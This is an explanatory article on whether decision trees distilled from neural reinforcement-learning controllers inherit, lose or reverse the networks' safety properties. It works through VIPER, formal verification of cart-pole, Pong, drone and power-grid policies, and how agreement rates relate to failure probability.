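# Are decision trees copied from neural policies as safe as the networks they imitate?

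## Policies, safety properties and copying a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and changes to earn more reward over time. It is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone what the network will do in a new situation. A decision tree is a much simpler controller that chooses an action through a sequence of threshold tests. People can read a small tree, and software can often prove things about it. Researchers therefore copy trained networks into trees by recording what a network does in many situations and fitting a tree to the record. This copying is called distillation, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student.

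A common small example is a pole hinged to the top of a cart, which the controller pushes left or right to keep the pole from falling. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a small network on a version of this task in which the cart also has to travel to the right. The network earned the full 200 points in all 100 test runs, so the pole never fell. The researchers then fitted trees of various sizes to the network's choices, and a tree with only three nodes also earned 200 points.

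A tree and the network it copies can have equally clean test records without being equally safe. The tree may drop the pole from some starting position where the network would have held it, or hold it where the network would have failed, and a finite number of test runs can easily miss either case. This matters to engineers who install the tree, since copying may have lost a safety property that the network had. It also matters to engineers who install the network and check the tree only because it is easier to check. A proof about the tree is useful to them only to the extent that the tree is known to behave like the network.

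### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical description of such a control problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A horizon T sets the number of steps in a run.

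For the cart and pole, a state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. There are two actions, push left and push right. Mechanics determines the next state, so for each state and action, one transition has probability 1. The usual reward is one point for each step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track.

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. When it runs in closed loop with the system, each action affects the next state, so the policy also determines which states occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for the distribution of states that policy π meets, averaged over the T steps of a run. Two policies that differ in only a few states can have very different distributions, because one different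 action early in a run may lead to states that the other policy never reaches.

In a decision tree policy, as Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe it, each internal node compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. Bastani and colleagues do not print the split in their three-node tree, so the following one is only an illustration:

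```
Is the pole swinging to the right (angular velocity > 0)?
 ├── yes:  push the cart right
 └── no:   push the cart left
```

The rule moves the cart back under the falling pole. Trained trees have the same structure but are often larger. One in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) has 59 nodes and begins by comparing the pole's velocity with −0.800. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reproduces another, which uses only the pole's angle and velocity. Being able to read a tree already helps somewhat with safety, because anyone can see that a tree with no test on the cart's position cannot react when the cart nears the end of the track.

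### Safety properties and failure probability

A safety property marks certain states as bad and requires the system to stay out of them. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, a method for repairing trees that have failed a safety check, give the strict form. Let S₀ be the set of start states and S_safe the set of acceptable ones. A policy is safe up to step n if

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the state s_t lies in S_safe.

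For the cart and pole, this means that from every permitted start state, the pole stays within its angle limit and the cart stays on its track for, say, 200 steps. A single start state from which the pole falls refutes the property. That state, or the run that begins there, is a counterexample.

Where chance plays a part, a total ban on bad states is often more than any policy can satisfy, and engineers settle for a probability. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study teams of drones that send each other messages, and they require the probability of a collision to stay below 1%. The quantity in question is the failure probability. With B for the set of bad states,

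F(π) = Pr[ s_t ∈ B for some t ≤ T ],

where π controls the system from a randomly drawn start state. A probabilistic safety property then has the form F(π) ≤ p for a stated p. The number F(π) has no meaning without a horizon, a set of bad states and a distribution of starts, and it can only rise as the horizon gets longer. The strict property is also slightly stronger than F(π) = 0. A continuous range of start positions may contain isolated bad ones which a random draw hits with probability zero, and the strict property covers those too.

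Test runs often give only a rough estimate of F(π). A policy that fails in 3% of all runs still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a failure (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The network of Bastani and colleagues may well fail much less often than that, but 100 failure-free runs are not enough to show this.

Two policies can have the same average reward but very different failure probabilities. Suppose a full run lasts 200 steps and each step earns one point. One policy keeps the pole up in 99 runs out of 100 and drops it halfway through the remaining one, so it averages 199 points. Another drops the pole on the last step of every run, after collecting 199 points, so it also averages 199. Their failure probabilities are 1% and 100%.

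Real policies show a milder version of the same gap. König and colleagues formally checked cart-pole trees whose average reward was close to the maximum. They could not verify any of them for the full 200 steps, and they could verify one for only 27. The trees may still keep the pole up, because the check slightly enlarges the set of reachable states and can raise false alarms. But none of these near-perfect scores came with a proof of safety, even though the reward here depends on exactly the event that the safety property forbids.

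Whether a run contains a failure depends on how B is defined. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a network that reconfigures a small simulated power grid. In one scenario, the tree kept the grid running for all three simulated weeks, but the load on one line briefly exceeded 120% of its limit. The run counts as a success because the simulator tolerates short overloads, but it violates a property that forbids any load over 120%.

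### Inherited, lost and reversed

Given one safety property and two policies, there are four possible outcomes, and three of them need a name.

| | Student satisfies the property | Student violates the property |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher satisfies the property** | Inherited | Lost |
| **Teacher violates the property** | Reversed | (both fail) |

For a given network and tree, the labels apply to each property separately. For example, the tree may inherit the property that the pole stays up but lose the property that the cart stays on the track.

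Thresholds also make the labels coarser than the failure probabilities behind them. With a limit of 1%, the property is lost if the teacher fails in 0.9% of runs and the student in 1.1%, although the two policies hardly differ. If the teacher fails in 0.1% of runs and the student in 0.9%, the student inherits the property even though it fails nine times as often. Both values of F are therefore useful where someone has measured them.

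Filling in the table requires checking both the network and the tree, but the network's result is often missing because networks are hard to verify, which is the reason for making a tree. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, proved a safety property of their cart-pole tree over ten steps but only tested the network, so strictly speaking, nobody knows whether that property is inherited or reversed.

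### From behavioural cloning to VIPER

The simplest way to copy a policy is behavioural cloning, which treats copying as classification. The teacher runs for a number of episodes, and the dataset pairs each state it visits with the action it took there. A standard learning algorithm then fits a student that predicts the action from the state. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this procedure as a baseline in *MAVIPER*, a method for extracting trees for teams of agents. The dataset can be large. Farooq and Iqbal collected 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, and at a depth of 15 each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes.

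Cloning is weak because its training data cover only states that the teacher visits. A mistake may take the student to a state that a good teacher would never reach, where the data offer no guidance. For example, a network that balances a pole well keeps it nearly upright, so the data contain few examples of how to rescue a pole that leans far over. A student that lets the pole lean is therefore likely to make another mistake. Ross and colleagues show that in the worst case such errors compound, and the total penalty grows with the square of the number of steps.

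Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first round is the same as cloning. In every later round, the current student controls the system, and the algorithm labels each state the student visits with the action the teacher would have taken there. A new student then learns from these examples and those from all earlier rounds. The dataset therefore comes to include the states that the student's own errors lead to, along with the teacher's corrections. The teacher can also control the system for part of the data collection, which keeps weak early students from filling the dataset with irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, where the teacher controls the system only in the first round, often works best.

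DAgger needs a teacher that can supply an action for any state on demand. This is a burden for a human teacher, as in the driving game on which Ross and colleagues tested the method, but a neural network can supply the actions with very little computation.

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), adapts DAgger to decision trees. It takes as input the teacher, the teacher's estimates of future reward, the number of runs per round (M) and the number of rounds (N). Its steps are listed below.

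1. Start with an empty dataset, and let the network itself be the first policy to run.
2. Run the latest policy M times and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and from the second round on it is the tree from the round before.
3. Label every recorded state with the network's action there, whatever the tree did.
4. Add the labelled states to those of all earlier rounds.
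5. Draw a new training set from this collection, at random but with unequal chances, so that states where a wrong action could cost a lot turn up more often.
6. Fit a decision tree to the new training set with CART, a standard method that repeatedly picks the single threshold test which best separates the actions.
7. Go back to line 2. After N rounds, return whichever of the N trees does best in cross-validation, which need not be the last.

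Line 5 is the main departure from DAgger. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward to expect if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher, and let V(s) be the same quantity when the teacher also chooses the first action. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

the difference between following the teacher at once and taking the worst available action first. Suppose the pole leans far over, the teacher's push leads to 150 more points, and the opposite push drops the pole after 5. The weight is then 145. With the pole upright and almost still, a wrong push costs perhaps one point before the teacher makes up for it, and the weight is 1. The leaning pole turns up in the training set 145 times as often, and a small tree will spend its few splits on getting it right.

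Some teachers, including the cart-pole network, have no Q-function. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. The weight then reflects how unlikely the network is to choose its least probable action, which only indirectly indicates how bad that action would be.

On Atari Pong, the weighting made a large difference to size: VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. DAgger's theoretical guarantees do not fully carry over to VIPER, because they require a convex loss and the loss of a decision tree is not convex. VIPER is therefore a heuristic with good empirical results. Its performance also depends on the teacher. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) ran VIPER with trees of at most 16 leaves on a cart-pole task where the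 maximum is 500 points. The trees averaged 367 and varied widely. Deep Q-networks, the type of teacher that VIPER uses, averaged only 306, while trees trained directly on reward, without a teacher, averaged 494. In a 2023 paper, Vos and Verwer raised a more basic objection to imitation, which is that a small tree cannot represent a complex policy and may waste splits on copying the teacher in states that the tree will never reach.

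None of the seven lines refers to a set of bad states. A VIPER tree gets information about safety only from the teacher's actions and its estimates of future reward. If the reward does not penalise a certain kind of failure, the weights will not focus training on the states where that failure is a risk.

### Why a tree is easier to check

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box in the state space, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in that box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains how to compute the boxes. The root's box is the whole space, with an unlimited interval for every feature. Each split cuts one interval at its threshold and leaves the others unchanged, so one pass through the tree produces the box of every leaf. The three-node tree above has two boxes, one with the pole swinging right and one with it swinging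 left or standing still.

A checker can use these boxes to follow all start states at once. In the method of König and colleagues, the set of start states is also a box, for example all states in which each of the four numbers lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The checker intersects this box with the leaf boxes. Each piece has a single action, so the checker can apply the equations of motion to the whole piece and obtain a new box that contains every state reachable from that piece in one step. It then tests whether any new box overlaps the bad states, and repeats the procedure on the new boxes.

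The number of boxes may grow quickly. With two leaves, each box can split in two at every step, which makes up to 1,024 boxes after ten steps and potentially far more than any computer could store after 200. In practice, many boxes do not straddle a threshold and so do not split, and König and colleagues drop any box that lies inside another one with the same action. The new boxes are usually somewhat too large, because the true set of reachable states is seldom a box. If these enlarged boxes never touch a bad state, then neither does the real system, which proves that it is safe. If they do touch one, the real system may still be safe, in which case the alarm is false.

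A neural network has no such list of boxes. Its action can change along slanted boundaries that depend on all the features at once, and there may be a great many of them. This difference matters even for the simpler problem of deciding whether a small change to one input can alter the output. Chen and colleagues solve this problem for a single tree in time proportional to its size. For networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. It is also NP-complete for ensembles of trees, so the advantage is limited to single trees.

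Even with a simple policy, verifying closed-loop behavior also requires a model of the system the policy controls, and a proof holds for the real system only as far as that model is accurate. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they could not verify closed-loop play there, however readable the tree was.

### Agreement between student and teacher

Studies of distillation commonly report how often the student picks the teacher's action. This is the agreement, or fidelity, of the two policies. For a distribution μ over states,

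agreement = Pr[ student(s) = teacher(s) ], with s drawn from μ.

In practice, researchers estimate how often the tree agrees with the network on a sample of states held out from the training data. Farooq and Iqbal used 20,000 such states and found 97.9% agreement on average.

Agreement is defined over a distribution of states μ, and the same two policies can have almost any agreement depending on μ. Suppose the teacher's runs yield 1,000 states, with the pole nearly upright in 990 and leaning in 10. If the student matches the teacher in every upright state and in none of the leaning ones, agreement on the teacher's states is 99%. The student handles a leaning pole badly, so its own runs contain a larger share of leaning states. If that share is a fifth, agreement on the student's states is 80%. On a test set of only leaning states, agreement is zero.

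The exact agreement figures of 97.9% for the drones and 78.3% for the power grid do not show which tree is the closer copy of its network, because they come from different kinds of states and different sets of actions. For the power grid, Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. Agreement might be higher or lower in the quieter states they left out. The network also had 219 actions to choose from, though two of them accounted for a large part of its choices. When Dmitruka and Freivalds counted a match whenever the tree's action was among the network's three most probable ones, agreement rose to 99.9%.

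## View one: the tree is deployed, so the tree is what must be checked

For an engineer who installs the tree, a safety proof matters much more than agreement with the network. The network labeled the training data, but after training only the tree controls the system, so only the tree needs checking. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) argue that the finished tree needs its own analysis because imitation doesn't guarantee correctness.

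This view relies very little on distillation, because a proof that starts from the tree and the equations of motion holds even if the teacher is unsafe and the tree is a poor copy of it. A good teacher and careful copying make the tree more likely to pass the check, but they do not change what a pass proves.

### Toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to make such proofs practical, and their case studies show how much a proof can add to good test results. In one study, a simplified version of Pong, a ball bounces without friction in a rectangle 30 units wide and 20 high, and the policy moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. A state consists of five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position.

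The network averaged the maximum score of 250 points over 50 runs, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also played perfectly. The researchers then used Z3, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints, to search for a game that the tree would lose.

To pose this question, they first had to write the tree and the game as one system. The tree takes a fixed action in each of its boxes, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces. The state space therefore splits into finitely many regions S₁, …, S_k, and in region S_i the next state is a linear function β_i of the present one. For each step t this gives the constraint

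φ_t: for every i, if s_{t−1} ∈ S_i, then s_t = β_i(s_{t−1}).

(The paper joins these conditions with "or", but the method only works with "and".)

A game of Pong can go on forever, but Z3 can handle only a finite number of steps. Bastani and colleagues solved this problem by proving that the ball always comes back. They assume that it moves at least one unit up or down per step, so a ball falling from the upper half reaches the bottom within 20 steps. It can start rising again only if it hits the paddle. If every such ball is rising at some point within 40 steps, the tree has not missed any. The ball then returns to the upper half and begins to fall again, where the same argument applies, so a check of 40 steps covers a game of any length.

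The constraints that go to Z3 describe the opposite of what the researchers hope for:

φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ (the ball starts in the upper half, falling) ∧ (the ball is not rising at any step from 1 to 40).

If no values satisfy all of these conditions, the tree never loses. Any values that do satisfy them describe a losing game from its first state to its last.

Z3 found a losing game. When the ball starts near the side of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor. They added one node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the counterexample and led to a proof. Each check took under five seconds. The longer paddle is a less convincing repair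 because it makes the task easier without changing the policy, and engineers can seldom change a real system so freely.

In a footnote, the researchers add that the network did not share this counterexample, but that they could not tell whether it had others. The original tree may therefore have lost a property that the network had, or both may have violated it from different starting points. The repaired tree satisfies the property. It is still unknown whether the network does, but this makes no practical difference to someone installing the repaired tree.

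### Cart-pole

The cart-pole proof is weaker than the one for Pong. The property is that the pole never leans beyond a set limit from any start in which each of the four state variables lies between −0.05 and 0.05. In this version of the task the cart keeps moving to the right, so the system doesn't return to an earlier state as the ball does in Pong, and the researchers checked only the first ten steps. Those steps would last a fifth of a second at the 0.02-second control period that Schilling and colleagues use for their own cart-pole. The researchers also replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is almost upright. Z3 completed the proof for the three-node tree in 1.5 seconds.

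Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove a stronger property, stability, on a version of the task where the cart does not have to travel. A controller is stable if every run that starts close enough to the goal state converges to it. The teacher network and the tree both earned the full 200 points, but neither was stable, because a pole that wobbles indefinitely without falling earns as much as one that comes to rest.

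They therefore replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a method from control theory that computes its actions from a model of the system and guarantees stability at least for the linearised system. The student was again a tree with three nodes, but each leaf now held a linear function of the state instead of a fixed push, so the force could shrink as the pole approached upright.

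The proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else nearby, and decreasing along every run, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The tree helps because the whole neighbourhood of the goal lies in one leaf, where the policy is a single linear function. The researchers could look for V among the quadratic functions sᵀPs, for which efficient optimisation methods exist. In 3.9 seconds they proved stability, for a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, from every start with all four variables within 0.03 of the goal.

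The stability proof does not use the iLQR teacher, and it would still be valid if somebody had written the tree by hand. But without a stable teacher, there would probably have been no stable tree to prove anything about. So on this view the teacher matters only as a way to get a tree that passes the check.

### How much harder a network is to check

One argument for installing the tree is that checking the network would take too long. Bastani and colleagues timed checks on Atari Pong. Without a model of the game, they could check only local robustness, which is how far every feature of a state can change before the policy may choose a different action. For a tree, this is the distance from the state to the nearest box with a different action. Checking the 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. The much larger tree that DAgger needed for the same score took 36 to 40 seconds.

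They used Reluplex, a leading verification tool at the time, to check a network on the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on the first four and failed to finish the last within an hour, even though it searched less precisely. The tree's teacher took images as input, so the researchers tested a different network, which they trained on the numerical features that the tree uses. Their timings compare how long it takes to check two kinds of policy and are not evidence that the tree was more or less robust than the network it copied.

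Robustness at single states also doesn't guarantee safety. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach a bad state over a long run, because small errors accumulate. The same survey shows that the tools for verifying networks have improved greatly since 2018. Programs that check a network's individual decisions are now mature. Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify a network's stability except exhaustive enumeration, but researchers now train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions and verify those, although doing so is still difficult.

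Checking whole runs still takes a lot of computation, because the tools overestimate the set of reachable states and the error grows with the length of the run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often had large errors of this kind, and that several long-established packages for reachability analysis have since added algorithms for networks. The argument for checking the tree is therefore stronger if it rests on the fact that the tree is the policy in use than if it rests on the claim that nobody can check a network.

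### Why trees are hard to verify in general

Trees are also hard to verify once they run in closed loop. Schilling and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable when there is no limit on how long the system runs, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every tree whether the system reaches its goal while avoiding all bad states. This holds even when each step just adds the chosen action to the state.

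Their proof turns computer programs into trees. It uses a machine with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction raises or lowers a counter by one, jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stops the machine. Such a machine can carry out any computation. The control system's state records both counters and the number of the current instruction. The upper part of the tree finds the current instruction by threshold tests, and each leaf holds the amounts to add to these three numbers.

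Suppose instruction 3 is "add one to the first counter". Its leaf holds (1, 0, 1), which raises the counter by one and moves to instruction 4. If instruction 3 is "go to instruction 7 if the first counter is zero", the tree tests whether that counter is at most 0. The leaf for "yes" holds (0, 0, 4) and the leaf for "no" holds (0, 0, 1). The stop instruction changes the instruction number to 0, which is the goal. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

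With a finite horizon, the problem becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method may take exponential time in the worst case. Splitting at thresholds can again multiply the sets of states at every step. Schilling and colleagues checked one tree with 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, for which splitting could in theory produce up to about 10⁵⁸ sets over 30 control periods.

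Trees distilled from networks are unlikely to behave like these artificial programs, and most of the possible pieces never occur. Still, the theorems limit what anyone can claim for trees. Closed-loop verification is undecidable for neural networks too, so the general theory gives trees no advantage there, and researchers would have to demonstrate any advantage on actual systems.

### Following a tree in continuous time

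The logical encoding that Bastani and colleagues used has another gap, because it covers the system only at the moments when the tree chooses an action. Schilling and colleagues illustrate the risk with a quadrotor drone that must stay inside a corridor. The drone may leave the corridor after one decision and return before the next, and checking only the decision times would miss this.

Their method follows whole sets of states, much as König and colleagues do with boxes, but it also covers the time between decisions. If a set straddles a threshold at the start of a control period, the algorithm splits the set at that threshold and encloses each part in a box. It then solves the equations of motion for each part over the entire period.

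It represents the solution as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. From this it computes an enclosure of all states the system passes through during the period, and this enclosure must not contain a bad state. It also computes a smaller enclosure of the states at the end of the period, from which the next round begins.

Most of the imprecision comes from cutting sets and enclosing the parts in boxes, so the difficulty depends more on how often the reachable states straddle a threshold than on the size of the tree. No cut is necessary if all the leaves that a set can reach have the same action.

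The algorithm can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time. If all the states at the start of some period lie inside sets it has already explored, continuing would reach no new states, so the result holds forever. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem, which only rules out a method that always succeeds.

Schilling and colleagues applied the method to five trees distilled from networks. For the quadrotor, they used behavioural cloning on only 500 state-action pairs. For the other systems, they used VIPER and then removed redundant nodes by hand.

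| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof establishes | Was the teacher verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | The drone reaches the end of the corridor without leaving it | Yes, in earlier work |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays almost upright forever | No result reported |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | 7 and 9 | The free end swings up to the goal height | No result reported |
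| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top of the hill within 132 steps | No result reported |

The quadrotor is a rare case in which proofs exist for both policies, so the label "inherited" applies. Other researchers had verified the network by dividing the start states into 16 subsets, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for all start states at once. Their paper gives the time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another, both far below the network's total of several hours. For the other systems, the property may be inherited or reversed.

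The cart-pole result is much stronger than the ten-step proof of 2018, because it uses the nonlinear equations and has no time limit. The tree pushes left if the pole leans left by more than a small angle or swings left quickly enough, and otherwise it pushes right. The proof shows that the pole's angle stays within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees (the paper prints "degrees" but must mean radians). The algorithm found the repeating pattern only in the pole's angle and angular velocity. The tree ignores the cart's position, and the proof does not rule out the cart eventually running off its track. König and colleagues also require the cart to stay on the track, which is one reason their horizons of 27 to fewer than 200 steps are not directly comparable.

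The range of start states matters just as much. According to König and colleagues, earlier mountain-car proofs, including this one, cover only 15–30% of the start positions the environment allows. A car that starts elsewhere has no guarantee, even though it uses the same verified tree.

### Ensembles of trees

A small tree sometimes cannot imitate a network well, and one remedy is to combine many trees. In a random forest or a set of gradient-boosted trees, each action's score is the sum of values from many trees, and the policy chooses the action with the highest score. People cannot read such a policy as they would a single tree, but software can still verify it in closed loop, as Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

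Predicate abstraction groups states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about them. For a robot near a wall, the questions might be whether it faces the wall and whether the wall is one step away, which gives four groups. The checker draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first group leads to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the start states to the unsafe ones, the policy is safe. Such a path may be a false alarm, because one arrow may end at one state in a group and the next arrow may begin at another. In that case, the checker adds a question that separates these states and tries again.

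Each arrow requires reasoning about only one of the policy's decisions. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) contrasts this with bounded model checking, where the solver has to handle a whole sequence of decisions together, as Z3 did for toy Pong.

Jain and colleagues answer the questions about single decisions with Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only limits on individual variables, so it can't directly handle a condition such as y − x = 3, which relates two of them. The researchers therefore add trees to the ensemble that give an action a large penalty wherever the condition fails, so that the action can be chosen only where the condition holds. In their experiments, Veritas was at least ten times faster than two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems.

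Jain and colleagues trained the ensembles on neural teachers for several planning tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and storing aircraft parts. In most tasks, the ensembles chose the teacher's action almost every time and earned about the same reward. The checker proved some ensembles safe within seconds, while checks of their teachers were still unfinished after 12 hours. Wherever the researchers could verify both, the best ensemble was safe if its teacher was. But they had already discarded every teacher and ensemble that failed in simulation, so this pattern may not hold for copies that haven't been screened in the same way.

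The result was different for a robot called Turtlebot. One of its networks was known to drive forward with an obstacle directly ahead, but the ensembles trained on that network turned away at the last step, and the checker proved them safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the ensembles for differing from the network. An engineer who judged the ensembles by the network would have rejected them.

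Predicate abstraction also helps verify networks, and Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) extend it from strict safety to probabilistic properties in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. A comparison of verification times using today's tools may therefore soon be out of date, as the 2018 timings now are.

### Objections and replies

All these proofs depend on the accuracy of a model, which is a fair criticism. The quadrotor equations, for example, leave out wind. But a proof about the network would also need a model, so the criticism is a reason to improve the model and does not favour the network. In some cases, modelling errors can be made harmless. Jain and colleagues let the Turtlebot's sensors change in more ways than the physical robot allows, which can cause false alarms but not missed collisions.

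A failed check is a more practical problem, because the engineer cannot install the tree and may not know how to correct it. Adding a node by hand worked for a tree with 31 nodes and one visible mistake, but it would be much harder with thousands of nodes. Some researchers have therefore automated the repair through retraining, which belongs to the fourth view.

The remaining objection is that a proof about the tree leaves the teacher's safety unknown. Supporters of this view accept that, but answer that nobody is going to run the teacher. This is a good answer where the tree performs about as well as the network, as in toy Pong, but it is less certain for harder tasks. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, and they report no safety proof for it. Schilling and colleagues acknowledge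 that their verified examples involve fairly simple control tasks, and a first attempt to verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down failed. The answer no longer applies if the engineer keeps the network in control because it performs better.

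## View two: the tree stands in for the network, and its safety carries over

Engineers may want to keep the network in control, for example because it performs better than any tree small enough to check. They still need to know whether the network is safe, but checking it directly may take too long or be impossible with existing tools. On the second view, they can check a tree instead. If the tree nearly always chooses the network's action, the two policies should produce similar runs, so a bad event that is rare under the tree should also be rare under the network.

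Engineers reason like this about most models. To calculate the load on a bridge, they use a simplified model and leave a margin for how the real bridge might differ. If the tree causes a collision in 0.3% of runs and the limit is 1%, the network could collide three times as often as the tree and still meet the limit. On this view, the tree can be an imperfect copy as long as there is some assurance that the gap in safety between the two policies is smaller than the margin.

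The view is most attractive for teams of agents, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with team size. Farooq and Iqbal apply it to their message-sending drones. They verify trees and conclude, with the help of simulations, that the trees' safety properties transfer to the networks.

### From drones to a model checker

Three to seven drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell. It observes 14 numbers, such as its position and velocity, and sends one of 128 message codes to the drones within 8 cells. In training, the networks earned 10 points for each target and 100 for capturing all three, and lost one point per collision, which occurs when two drones occupy the same cell. Most of the results are for teams of five.

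The first stage is to describe the state in a form that suits a tree. A tree tests one number at a time, so it cannot easily compute the distance to a target from two pairs of coordinates. Trees that used only the raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of states. Farooq and Iqbal computed 50 features from the state. The match rate rose to 89.4% with spatial features such as distances, to 94.7% with features of the messages, and to 97.9% with features of the task, such as the time remaining. The finished trees use 32 to 38 of these features and test the distance to the nearest target most often.

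Agreement also depended on the type of network. Farooq and Iqbal tried two other types, in which the drones send continuous vectors instead of codes. These networks succeeded at the task almost as often, but their trees agreed with them in only 84.7% and 86.3% of states. Someone who plans to verify a tree may therefore want to choose a network that is easy to copy.

The next stage translates the trees into the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM takes a complete model of a random system and computes the probability of an event without sampling. Every test in a tree must use whole numbers that the model tracks, so a test of whether a target lies within 3.5 cells becomes a test of whether the squared distance is at most 12. Features that depend on the past, such as how varied a drone's last five moves were, need extra variables.

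Movement on the grid is deterministic, so the model's randomness comes from the drones' starting positions and from two things Farooq and Iqbal added. One is noise at the leaves. Most leaves cover a few states where the network would not take the leaf's action, so in the model the drone takes that action only with a certain probability, 0.94 on average, and otherwise picks another action at random. Farooq and Iqbal estimated these probabilities from held-out data.

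The other addition is a simplified model of the neighbours. A model of the full team would be too large, so PRISM checks two drones at a time, with the rest of the team modelled as random processes. The researchers estimated how these neighbours move from 1,000 simulated runs. They distinguished 48 situations by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, with a median of 87 samples per situation.

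For each pair of drones, PRISM computes the probability that they ever collide, and the sum over all pairs gives a limit for the team:

Pr[any collision] ≤ Σ Pr[drones i and j collide], summed over all pairs i < j.

The sum can overestimate the team's collision probability but not underestimate it, because it counts a run twice if two pairs collide in it. A team of five drones has 10 pairs and a team of seven has 21. For seven drones the sum was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulation. The method becomes too cautious for larger teams. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% each the sum would be 1.35%, so the team would fail a 1% limit even if its true collision probability were below 1%. Checking all 18 properties takes 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

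### The tree's results and the network's

The five-drone model satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks 10,000 times and compared six of the properties to see whether these results carry over.

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Network (sampled) | Gap in points (interval half-width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 (±0.09) |
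| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 (±0.26) |
| Separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 (±0.29) |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 (±0.25) |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 (±0.98) |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 (±0.68) |

These figures partly support the view. The gaps between the tree and the network on the three safety measures are much smaller than the margins to the limits, and both policies meet all three requirements, so the tree appears to inherit the network's safety properties. The tree did worse than the network on all six measures, so anyone who judged the network by the tree here would have underestimated the network's safety.

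However, the claim that safety transfers is broader than the evidence, because Farooq and Iqbal compare the tree and the network on only three of the five safety properties. They report the other two, deadlock (0.8%) and keeping the team connected (94.3%), only for the tree model. They also write that the safety gaps all lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each gap is larger than the half-width printed beside it, so the two policies probably differ slightly in safety. The collision gap is the least certain, because it is only 0.1 points and rounding to a tenth of a point could account for most of it.

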